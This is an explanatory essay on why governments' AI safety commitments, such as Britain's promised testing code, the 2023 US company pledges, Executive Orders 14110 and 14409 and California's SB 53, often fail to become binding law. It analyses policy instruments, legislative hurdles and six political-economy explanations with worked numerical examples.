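# Why governments announce AI safety commitments that do not become law

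## Pledges, executive orders and statutes: what each one binds and how it ends

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by a government, or by companies at a government's request, that they will address the risks of artificial intelligence. Governments have announced many since 2023, such as company pledges, promised bills, executive orders and declarations at international summits, but far fewer statutes have followed. Many of the commitments concern pre-release testing, in which a government or another outside body examines a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) before the public can use it. Britain, the White House under two presidents and the state of California have each used a different tool to try to secure such testing, or at least a public account of a model's risks.

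In Britain, the commitment was a minister's promise. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave evidence on 3 December 2024 for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He planned to make the voluntary code on testing that AI companies already worked under law, without changing its content: "I am merely putting it on to a statutory footing." The promise did not bind companies, and it did not legally bind the government, since no court can order a minister to introduce a bill. MPs could only ask about it again. The government could drop the promise without any formal act. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on independent testing, warning that Britain could lose access to technology from abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory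 frontier AI testing* (2026).

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House that they would test the security of their AI systems internally and externally before release. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that where the pledges mentioned particular systems, they meant models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the companies did not specify who would audit the technology or hold them to account. Any of the seven could abandon its pledge at any time.

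An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The framework lets a developer give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before "other trusted partners" receive it. Agencies must offer this arrangement, but developers can decline it. Section 3 gives agencies no authority to create a mandatory licence, and under section 5 nobody can sue the government for failing to carry out the order. Enforcement therefore depends on the president's control over officials. A later president can end the order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on the first day of the new administration, according to Mondaq (2026).

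California passed a statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The state's Attorney General enforces the Act through a civil penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025) gives the maximum as $1 million. The duty would end only if the legislature repealed it, a court struck it down, or Congress passed a federal law that displaced it (preemption). SB 53 requires less than Kyle promised in that it gives the government no right to test anything, but it is the only one of the four under which a state can penalise a company for not complying.

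### Soft law, hard law and the resources of government

Pledges, executive orders and statutes are all policy instruments, the tools a government uses to get a result. Howlett's *What Is a Policy Instrument?* defines these as techniques that involve "the utilization of state authority or its conscious limitation". Because the definition includes limiting authority, a government that asks for a pledge instead of passing a law has still chosen an instrument, whatever its reasons.

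Soft law consists of written rules or expectations that carry no legal penalty of their own. Hard law consists of legally binding rules that courts or regulators can enforce. Between the two lies a good deal of middle ground, and the usual way to map it comes from the study of treaties. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, separate three dimensions:

- **Obligation**: a rule legally binds the actor, whose conduct is then open to scrutiny under the general rules and procedures of the law.
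- **Precision**: the rule defines without ambiguity what the actor must, may or must not do.
- **Delegation**: third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to apply and interpret the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Abbott and colleagues take a domestic statute as their model of hard law. An Act of Congress that caps emissions of a pollutant binds everyone in the country, sets an unambiguous requirement, and leaves courts and agencies to apply it. Obligation, precision and delegation can each vary independently. In ranking the combinations, they give most weight to obligation, then delegation, and least to precision, because a strong court can make a vague rule precise over time, as American judges did with the Sherman Antitrust Act's ban on conspiracies in restraint of trade. Precise wording, however, cannot make a non-binding agreement enforceable.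 The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but expressly non-binding.

Abbott and colleagues also separate a rule's form from its content, so a non-binding declaration and a treaty may contain the same text. Kyle's proposal kept the same code and only increased the obligation to follow it. They leave compliance out of their definition too. A pledge that companies keep may produce more testing than a statute nobody enforces, and the three dimensions can't be used to tell which of these a country has.

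In *John Gaus Award Essay 2021*, the political scientist Christopher Hood names four resources a government can use. Nodality is its place in networks of information, which lets it send and receive messages. Authority is the power to forbid, permit or require. Treasure is money or its equivalents, and organisation is the capacity to act physically, with staff and equipment. Hood's examples come from the Covid pandemic, when France made people fill in a form before leaving home (authority) and Britain paid employers to keep idle staff (treasure).

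The four testing commitments fall on the two schemes roughly as follows.

| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Main resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle's promise, 2024 | None in law | Low: no bill text | None, though Kyle also promised an independent testing institute | Information |
| Company pledges, 2023 | None when made | Low: testing, with no named auditor | None | Information |
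| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | On agencies only | High on deadlines, low on terms for developers | Moderate: the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify | Authority over agencies, and organisation |
| SB 53, 2025 | On developers | Fairly high: what to publish, where and when | High: Attorney General and courts | Authority |

The four make little use of money, though a government could pay for testing or refuse to buy untested models. Britain has organisation without authority, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) has expert staff who test frontier models but no right to demand a model for testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, credits voluntary cooperation with making the institute's work possible, but warns that such cooperation does not guarantee access before release.

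A statute can also be soft law. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Passing an Act therefore doesn't guarantee hard law, which depends on what the Act obliges people to do.

### From announcement to working law

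Before a minister's announcement becomes a rule that changes what a company does, it must go through consultation and drafting, get a place in the legislative programme, pass the legislature and come into force. It also needs secondary rules and an enforcer with a budget. A promise can stop at any of these stages, and those that stop early leave the least trace.

Britain's Labour Party promised binding AI rules before it took office. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, recalls that Kyle said in February 2024 that the party would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share testing data. Labour's manifesto for that year's election pledged binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The promise reappeared that July in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the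 coming session of Parliament. Bird & Bird observed that neither the speech nor the briefing notes indicated what a bill would contain. The next step should be a consultation, in which the government publishes proposals and invites responses. Ministers said they would do this "shortly", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. No general rule sets a deadline, so a promise can remain at this stage indefinitely without anyone cancelling it.

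A pledge can promise "external testing" without specifying who tests, what they test for, or what happens if the model fails, but whoever drafts a statute has to define all three. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill in preparation that would make AI companies' existing commitments binding, and cautioned that experts did not agree on which risks were most pressing or how best to evaluate future systems.

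A finished draft then needs parliamentary time, for which every department competes. Kyle said in November 2024 that the bill would come the following year, Tech Monitor reported, but a minister's timetable does not secure that time. Passage can be slow even for a government with a large majority. At the December hearing, Kyle complained to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that members of the House of Lords had just tabled 230 amendments to a separate bill on the use of data. California passed SB 53 fairly quickly by comparison. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025, the state Senate's vote to 28 May, the Assembly's to 12 September, and the governor's signature to 29 September.

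A law that has been passed may still not take effect. Its duties apply only from their commencement date, which is 1 January 2026 for SB 53. British Acts often leave the date to ministers, who may never choose one. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required age checks on commercial pornography sites, but in October 2019 the government announced that it would not bring the duty into force.

Secondary rules are the detailed regulations that ministers or agencies write under an Act. When a statute creates a duty but leaves these rules to set out how it works, companies may have little to comply with until the rules appear, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out. Once the rules exist, the enforcer needs staff and money every year, so a legislature can withhold funding for a law it would not vote to repeal. Executive orders have the same weakness. Agencies carry out Order 14409 "subject to the availability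 of appropriations", which means money that Congress has voted.

The stage at which a promise tends to fail depends on the constitution. In Westminster systems, such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, ministers sit in parliament and usually control the lower house's timetable. A government with a secure majority can pass most bills it really wants, so when its promises fail, they tend to fail before a bill exists. Minority governments in Canada and Australian governments without a Senate majority find it harder to pass bills. In the United States, the president cannot introduce a bill. Both houses of Congress must pass the same text, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president may then veto the result. A president can sign an executive order without a vote in Congress, but the order can place a duty on a private company only where the Constitution or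 an earlier Act of Congress gives the president that power. The lack of a statute is therefore better evidence of the government's own reluctance in the United Kingdom than in the United States.

Bills also lapse if they do not pass in time. In the UK, a bill that has not passed by the end of a parliamentary session lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over, and no unfinished bill survives the dissolution of Parliament before an election. Canadian bills lapse when a session ends, as the country's AI bill did in January 2025, although the House of Commons can revive them in the next session. In the US Congress, every unfinished bill lapses at the end of the two-year term, and its sponsors must start again.

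### When a broken pledge breaks the law

A company that ignores its own pledge can still face a regulator, because Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. Suppose a developer tells customers that outsiders test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has tested. The FTC could bring a case without an AI statute, but it would have to show that the statement was false and that it mattered to customers.

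The agency has used this power on technology companies' promises before. In 2014 it accused Snapchat of misleading users by claiming that their messages disappeared, when recipients could easily keep them. The company settled and accepted independent monitoring of its privacy practices for 20 years. A first offence of this kind usually leads to an order, not a fine, but breaking the order brings civil penalties. This is one form of hardening, the process by which a soft rule becomes binding.

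This route is narrow, though. The promise has to reach consumers and be definite enough to be false, and a pledge to work towards safer systems probably meets neither condition. The FTC's leaders also decide which cases to bring. And although the law punishes the false statement, it doesn't ensure that the company runs the test, because a company that openly withdraws a pledge before changing its conduct has arguably deceived nobody.

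Lawyers still take the risk seriously. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The risk gives companies a reason to describe their testing vaguely, because a precise description makes a breach easier to prove. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may rewrite the framework, but the text the California Legislature adopted requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

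### What counts as "not followed by legislation"

A commitment that does not become law as announced can have one of four outcomes. The government may never introduce a bill, as has been the case so far with Kyle's promise of a statutory testing code. It may introduce one that lapses. It may pass a narrower law than it announced. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 British ministers tabled a clause in a cyber security bill that would let them inspect AI companies and test their platforms. If Parliament passes it, the clause would supply some of the powers a frontier AI bill might have contained. Finally, the law may pass but its duties may take effect late, or not at all. Prabhakar and colleagues record that the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and that a later regulation revised the schedule for several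 of its obligations on high-risk systems. Delay is the mildest of the four outcomes because the duty stays on the statute book and a government has to legislate again to remove it.

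## Six explanations for a commitment without a law

Governments that promise AI rules and then do not pass them rarely fully explain why. Six explanations could apply. Most come from research on pollution, technology policy and the design of government agencies, much of it decades older than frontier AI. Several can be true in the same case, but they differ on what would have to change before a law passed.

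### Learning before legislating

A government may hold back because it does not yet know what a law should require. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this as the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, governments can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The legal scholar Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, adds that technologies develop ever faster, while legislatures are often gridlocked and regulators are slow to revise their rules. A statute that named a particular test for AI models could be out of date before it came into force.

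A government that takes this problem seriously would start with a soft instrument, which it can revise easily. Officials would watch how companies carry out their pledges, then write what worked into law or conclude in good faith that no law was needed. In *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Liu (2026) defends soft law as this kind of testing ground but treats a statute as the proper end of the process.

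Collingridge's dilemma supports waiting only up to a point, because the other half of the dilemma is that delay makes a technology harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how companies and users develop an interest in a technology's continued use and expansion, which makes later rules harder to impose. Genus and Stirling list remedies that Collingridge proposed besides waiting, such as keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that tolerate error. A government following that advice could legislate early if it made the law easy to amend.

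*Social Control of Technological Risks* also compares the dilemma with forty years of environmental and safety regulation, and finds it real but less disabling than its strongest version implies. Regulators did well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, for example by emitting a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where accidents are hard to predict but a limited number of competent operators can build in several layers of protection. They struggled with newly discovered causes of harm and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to resemble these hard cases in how little regulators know about it. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a government can be fairly sure whom to regulate even if it is unsure what to require.

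Uncertainty can also be convenient. The same article recounts an argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear, and political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of the range of estimates. A minister who asks for more evidence on AI may be responding to similar pressure.

If a government is delaying legislation in order to learn, it should be paying for research, stating what evidence would settle the matter and revising its guidance as results arrive. Its willingness to legislate should also rise or fall with the evidence, so an alarming test result should make a bill more likely. If its position stays the same regardless of the results, it is probably waiting for some other reason.

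### Veto players and scarce time

A government may want a law but be unable to pass one because a veto player objects. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* defines a veto player as "an actor whose consent is necessary to change policy". Tsebelis (1995) argued in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. The number alone can mislead, because two chambers that want the same thing are little more of an obstacle than one. Unity matters because a bill's sponsors can win over individual members of a party only if it is divided.

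Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applied similar reasoning to the US Congress. In its model, the 100 senators voting on AI regulation would stand in a line from those who want the least to those who want the most. Under the 60-vote rule for ending debate, 41 senators who prefer existing policy can stop a bill that the other 59 support. If the president vetoes a bill, 34 senators can block an override, which needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Existing policy therefore survives if it falls anywhere within a wide range on the line, which Krehbiel called the gridlock interval. An election can change the majority party without changing the vote of the senator who decides whether a bill passes.

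Competition for legislative time can also stop a bill that nobody opposes. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) includes the other useful policies that a regulator must give up among the drawbacks of seeking a law. For a Westminster government with a majority, this trade-off probably matters more than outright opposition. But when ministers who control the timetable blame a lack of time, they also reveal that they gave other business priority over the bill.

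If veto players are the main obstacle, there should be a bill with identifiable opponents, and it should advance when one of them loses a seat or wins a concession. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025, fits the first part of this pattern, as it was still in committee when Liu wrote in September 2026. A government with a secure majority that never publishes a draft does not fit, unless the resistance comes from inside the government, such as from a finance ministry.

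### The pledge as a substitute for a law

Companies may offer a pledge to prevent a law, and a government may accept it to avoid the work of legislating. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models this for pollution, with a regulator and a polluter bargaining under the threat of legislation. The journal version is *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

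The company's side of the bargain needs three quantities. L is what the law would cost the company. The probability p is the legislative threat, meaning the chance, as the company sees it, that the law will pass if there is no agreement. V is the cost of the voluntary commitment. A company that refuses to make the commitment pays L with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, so it expects to pay p × L. It accepts the commitment if

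V ≤ p × L

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on p, the chance of a law. Suppose a law on pre-release testing would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer puts p at 0.6. It will accept a voluntary testing programme costing up to $60 million, the law's expected cost. Then an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation, and p falls to 0.1. The developer would now accept a programme costing at most $10 million, although nobody has repudiated the pledge or changed its text. If it had promised to spend $50 million, it would have been saving $10 million compared with the expected cost of a law before the election, but would be overspending by $40 million afterwards. If the pledge is vaguely worded, the developer can cut its spending without withdrawing, by running fewer or cheaper tests.

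Segerson and Miceli found that a regulator and a single company can always reach some agreement that both prefer to the gamble on a law, but how much the company does under it depends on p, the probability that a law would pass. If p is high enough, the agreement can reach the level that would be best for society, though this is not guaranteed. Fleckinger and Glachant explain why a regulator would knowingly accept a weaker pledge than it wants. A smaller improvement that is certain can be worth more than a chance of a larger one, and the regulator avoids the work of getting a bill passed.

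When several companies are involved, each gains if the law never comes, whether or not it has signed. Each would therefore rather leave the burden to the others, and Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies in an industry still have reason to take part. This reasoning suggests that only some frontier developers would sign a pledge, even when the threat of a law is real.

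A company that cares little about future costs may also sign a pledge it doesn't intend to keep, merely to postpone a law. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) analyzes agreements with no legal force, where the regulator's only sanction is to ask for a law later. The company complies only if doing so costs less than the future law plus the lobbying it would pay for, both discounted because they lie in the future. If a law would cost the company $100 million and lobbying $10 million, and it values a dollar of future cost at 70 cents today, it will spend up to $77 million on compliance. At 20 cents, it will spend at most $22 million. Glachant assumes that the legislature always acts once the regulator asks. If that is uncertain, the company will spend even less.

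The threat of a law determines the size of a pledge, but a pledge can also reduce the threat. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that companies can forestall a law by acting early and doing part of what it would require, because political organisation is expensive for consumers. Suppose a law would be worth $80 million to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them $30 million, so they would campaign. If companies voluntarily deliver an improvement worth $55 million, a law would add only $25 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign, and consumers would no longer campaign. The paper also found some support for the broader theory in American data, where companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation was greater.

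Fleckinger and Glachant describe the same effect within government. In their model, the regulator can raise p by gathering evidence and making the case to legislators, but each further increase costs more than the last. The regulator stops when another small increase would cost as much as it is expected to gain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a testing law is worth $120 million to the government and that raising the chance to p costs $100 million × p². The government's best choice is p = 0.6. Now suppose the company spends $20 million on testing before anyone asks, and that this testing is worth $80 million to the government. A law would then add only $40 million, so the government's best choice falls to p = 0.2.

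The company's position in any later negotiation also improves. If talks fail, it has a 0.2 chance of paying $100 million and a 0.8 chance of paying only the $20 million it already spends, for an expected cost of $36 million. The table lists the results and adds a row for a company that successfully lobbies for a weaker bill.

| Illustrative situation | Chance of a law | Cost of the law to the company | Most the company will accept |
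|---|---|---|---|
| Before the election | 0.6 | $100m | $60m |
| After the election | 0.1 | $100m | $10m |
| Before the election, with a weaker bill | 0.6 | $50m | $30m |
| After the company has acted first | 0.2 | $100m | $36m, including the $20m already spent |

Whether this harms the public depends on what the government does next. Fleckinger and Glachant found that early voluntary action makes society better off if the government's only other tool is a law, and worse off if the government then negotiates an agreement from the weaker position. When they assumed that officials could influence how strict the law was, but not its chance of passing, early action made no difference to welfare. Their main result therefore applies better to a British government with a majority, which has a lot of influence over whether a bill passes, than to an American president.

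Evidence from outside the models also suggests that voluntary agreements can take the place of laws. The economists Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for such agreements led several OECD countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes. But the models treat a law purely as a cost to the company, which may be less accurate for AI than for pollution. A large AI developer might welcome a law that burdened smaller rivals more or replaced differing state rules, in which case fear of legislation would not explain its pledge.

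If this explanation is right, companies should offer the most when a bill looks likely and scale back their commitments when it does not, and ministers should cite the pledges as a reason not to legislate. A well-publicised breach should revive the bill, because the government loses much of what it was getting without a law.

### Credit now, costs later

A politician gets credit for an announcement on the day, while most of the difficulties of a law come later. Ministers have to choose between competing tests, companies complain about the burden, and voters blame the government if the new regulator misses something. Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) argued that political acts often reassure a wide public that someone is dealing with a threat, while well-organised groups continue to get the substance of what they want. Most voters will see the headline about a summit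 declaration, but few will check two years later whether a bill followed.

Politicians can also use non-binding commitments to shift blame. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, De Figueiredo (2001) cites the political scientist Arnold's argument that legislators hand decisions to independent agencies so that they can blame the agencies for the results. Similarly, if a company voluntarily pledges to test its models and an untested one causes harm, a minister could blame the company for breaking its word.

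A politician who announces a commitment that never becomes law may have been sincere at the start. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described time inconsistency, in which the best plan today is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will not build flood defences there. Once people have built houses there anyway, protecting them becomes the better policy, so the government builds the defences. People who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

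A threat to regulate AI can have the same weakness. In the example above, a testing law was worth $120 million to the government before companies acted and $40 million afterwards. A minister could sincerely threaten a law, see companies respond, and then find that the bill is no longer worth the parliamentary time. Companies that expect this will do less in the first place. Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to bind policymakers with rules. For AI, that might mean an Act whose duties begin automatically if companies miss a target, so ministers do not have to decide again.

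If a commitment was purely symbolic, there should be no sign from the outset that anyone planned to carry it out, such as a drafting team, a consultation paper or money. If the explanation is time inconsistency, there should be signs that officials started preparing a bill and stopped once companies responded. It is doubtful how well symbolic commitments reassure people about AI. Liu cites a Pew Research Center report from February 2026 in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The report predates Order 14409 but followed two and a half years of pledges and orders.

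### Competition between states and dependence on foreign companies

A country that regulates alone may lose investment to others, while those countries get some of the safety benefit. Suppose a testing rule would bring a country benefits worth 5, but it would lose investment worth 8 if no rival had the rule, and 2 if rivals adopted it too. Every country would be better off if all adopted the rule, but none wants to go first. Böhringer and Rutherford describe this reluctance in environmental policy, where governments in many OECD countries avoided taxes and regulations for fear of losing production and jobs. In American AI policy, according to Liu, Order 14409 limits government review to 30 days out of concern that a longer review might slow innovation.

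Dependence on foreign companies can also weaken a government's threat to legislate. A developer can respond to a law in a small market by releasing its model there late or not at all, which limits its loss to the value of that market. In the earlier example, a law that would cost $100 million and had a 0.6 chance of passing supported a pledge of up to $60 million. If the country's whole market is worth only $30 million to the developer, it will leave rather than pay more than that, and the same threat supports a pledge of no more than $18 million. The British business secretary made this kind of argument when warning about losing access to foreign technology.

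The two problems have different solutions. An agreement with rival states should ease the fear of losing investment. A country worried about access needs an alternative supplier, or allies who will impose the same condition together. A foreign developer also has little to gain by leaving a small market over a rule if it already follows a similar rule in a larger one.

Ministers can overstate both problems, and companies have good reason to exaggerate their willingness to leave. If the concern is genuine, we would expect the government to support abroad the rule it won't adopt alone at home, and to reintroduce the bill once competitors have adopted binding rules. We would also expect large markets to legislate before small ones. If competitors legislate and the government still does nothing, competition was probably not what held it back.

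### Turnover of governments, ministers and officials

A commitment may fail because the people who made it leave office. The clearest AI example is Trump's revocation of Biden's order. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that American politicians anticipate this and protect their policies in advance. As de Figueiredo's working paper recounts the argument, the politicians in power can design an agency, but whoever wins power next has every legal right to dismantle it. Those in power therefore write detailed duties into the law, restrict political oversight and give the courts a larger role. They put these protections in a statute because the many veto points that make an American law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. The drawback is that rigid rules make the agency less effective and limit its creators' own control over it.

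Moe and Caldwell noted that the method works poorly in parliamentary systems, where a new majority can repeal a law as easily as the old one passed it. A statute therefore gives a British minister less protection than it gives an American president, although a successor would still have to find parliamentary time to repeal it.

*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), the journal version of de Figueiredo's argument, concludes that in systems with many veto points, only groups with weak electoral prospects will entrench their policies. This helps explain why a government that might lose an election would still issue a short-lived executive order. In a simplified example that ignores the discounting of future benefits, an entrenched AI law delivers 60% of a flexible policy's full value whichever party governs, while the flexible policy delivers its full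 value only when the party that made it is in office. A party that expects to govern 30% of the time does better with the entrenched law, but one that expects to govern 80% of the time does better to keep the policy flexible and restore it each time it returns to office.

De Figueiredo's working paper adds that the effect of close elections varies. When both parties have similar prospects, they tend to make the same choice, entrenching their policies if that requires giving up little and not if it requires giving up a lot.

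Where entrenchment is impossible, as in a parliamentary system, parties may still leave each other's policies alone. De Figueiredo models this as a repeated game between two parties. Whichever is in power decides whether to overturn the other's programme. A party gets 1 in each period when only its own programme is running, and β, a number between 0 and 1, when both programmes are. If either party ever overturns the other's programme, the other retaliates at every later opportunity. With γ for a party's chance of winning each election and δ for the weight it gives to the next period, it will leave its rival's programme alone if

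β ≥ 1 − δ(1 − γ)

If δ = 0.9 and each party has an even chance of winning, both hold back as long as sharing is worth at least 0.55. If one party wins nine times in ten, it holds back only when sharing is worth at least 0.91, because it has little reason to fear retaliation. AI commitments in a parliamentary system should therefore last longest where the parties are evenly matched, and be most at risk when a dominant party returns to power after a rare defeat.

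The governments with most reason to entrench an AI safety policy in statute are those that expect to lose office, but they often lack the votes to get a bill past the veto players. Governments that have the votes may expect to return to office, and so settle for an order they can reissue. De Figueiredo concludes that the conditions for entrenchment are rare, so a government's failure to protect a policy from its successors needs no special explanation.

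Turnover also happens inside a government, among both ministers and officials. A new minister inherits the work of keeping a predecessor's promise but gets little of the credit for having made it. Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, model a civil service under presidents who make policy centrally. In their model, officials who care about policy lose motivation, and some quit to avoid carrying out measures they dislike. As the White House alternates between opposed extremes, the moderates leave. A later government that wanted to revive an AI bill might then have few officials left who knew how to write it.

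If turnover is the cause, a commitment should end soon after a change of government, minister or department, without any new evidence about AI. Executive orders and ministerial promises should be the first to end, and statutes the last. Turnover does not explain a promise that fades while the same minister stays in the same post.

### Where the explanations conflict

The reasons ministers give do little to show which explanation is right. A minister who wants to avoid a fight with companies can cite the need for more evidence, a crowded timetable or competition from abroad. Drafts, budgets, dates and company behaviour are better evidence because they are harder to fake.

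The substitution and veto-player explanations differ on whether a law was ever likely. In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies make pledges because a law may well pass. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, proposes that governments may instead use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition has already made a tax infeasible. In that case p, the probability of a law, is close to zero, and companies will accept almost no burden unless they get something in return, which in Lyon's account is modest technical help and good publicity. If AI companies accepted a burdensome pledge and received nothing in return, that suggests they feared a law. If the pledge required little of them and came with favourable publicity or access to officials, that suggests they did not fear one, and that cancelling the pledge would not have produced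 a statute.

Learning and substitution are easy to confuse because in both cases a government tries a pledge, likes the result and drops its bill. They differ when companies are behaving well but the evidence on AI risk is still unsettled. A government that is trying to learn should then keep studying the risks and keep a draft bill ready, while one that has accepted the pledge as a substitute should lose interest in the bill, even though it knows no more about the risks than before.

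An election can weaken a pledge by reducing the threat of legislation or by replacing officeholders, and the two can be distinguished by timing. Companies that respond to the threat should cut back their efforts to meet the pledge as soon as the polls shift, before any new minister takes office. If turnover is the cause, little should change until the new officeholders act.

An American president may issue an executive order because a bill lacks the votes in Congress or because a statute seems unnecessary. If the president sent Congress a serious proposal and lost, veto players probably stopped it. Never trying despite having the votes is better evidence for de Figueiredo's view that governments expecting to return to power do not make sacrifices to entrench their policies.

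The learning and competition explanations both predict that a cautious country will legislate after others have. A country waiting for evidence should wait until it can see how the foreign law performed, which may take years. A country worried about investment should be willing to legislate once its rivals are bound, whether or not their law works.

When a promise disappears after a reshuffle, symbolic politics and turnover can look the same from outside. The difference is how much work the first minister left behind. If there was a draft bill, a consultation paper and a team with a budget, the successor stopped a real effort to legislate, but if there was only a speech, the promise had already stalled before the minister changed.

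## The United States, 2023 to January 2025: company pledges and an order the next president revoked

The Biden administration presented the companies' AI pledges as a stopgap until binding rules arrived. On 21 July 2023 Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce them. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces the text, in which the White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks would require new laws. In the accompanying fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration said it was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

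The companies made eight promises. They would test their models, share information about risks, protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that the companies did not say how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or whether senior managers had to see the results first.

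The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text did not tie the pledges to Biden's term. OpenAI posted the same wording on its website, in *Moving AI governance forward*, so the Federal Trade Commission might have been able to act against the company for deceptive claims.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action" and repeated that it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The July pledges covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, which would have exempted most of what the newcomers made. The September text, the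 White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. But it also added qualifiers, such as requiring companies to give attention to dangers like biological weapons only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

### What Executive Order 14110 could require

Biden signed the promised order on 30 October 2023. It appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). To place duties on companies, the White House relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning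 large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running flat out, would reach the main threshold in

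10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

No model known at the time had used that much computing, so the order was aimed at the next generation.

DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note, suggested in July that the pledges might serve as a framework for later government action. Section 4.2 of the order partly bears this out. Companies had promised to test for biological, cyber and self-replication risks, and three months later some of them were legally required to report the results of such tests. But section 4.2 required only reporting, so officials had no power under it to block a model that had done badly. And until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, issued guidance on red-teaming, a developer that ran no tests had no results to report.

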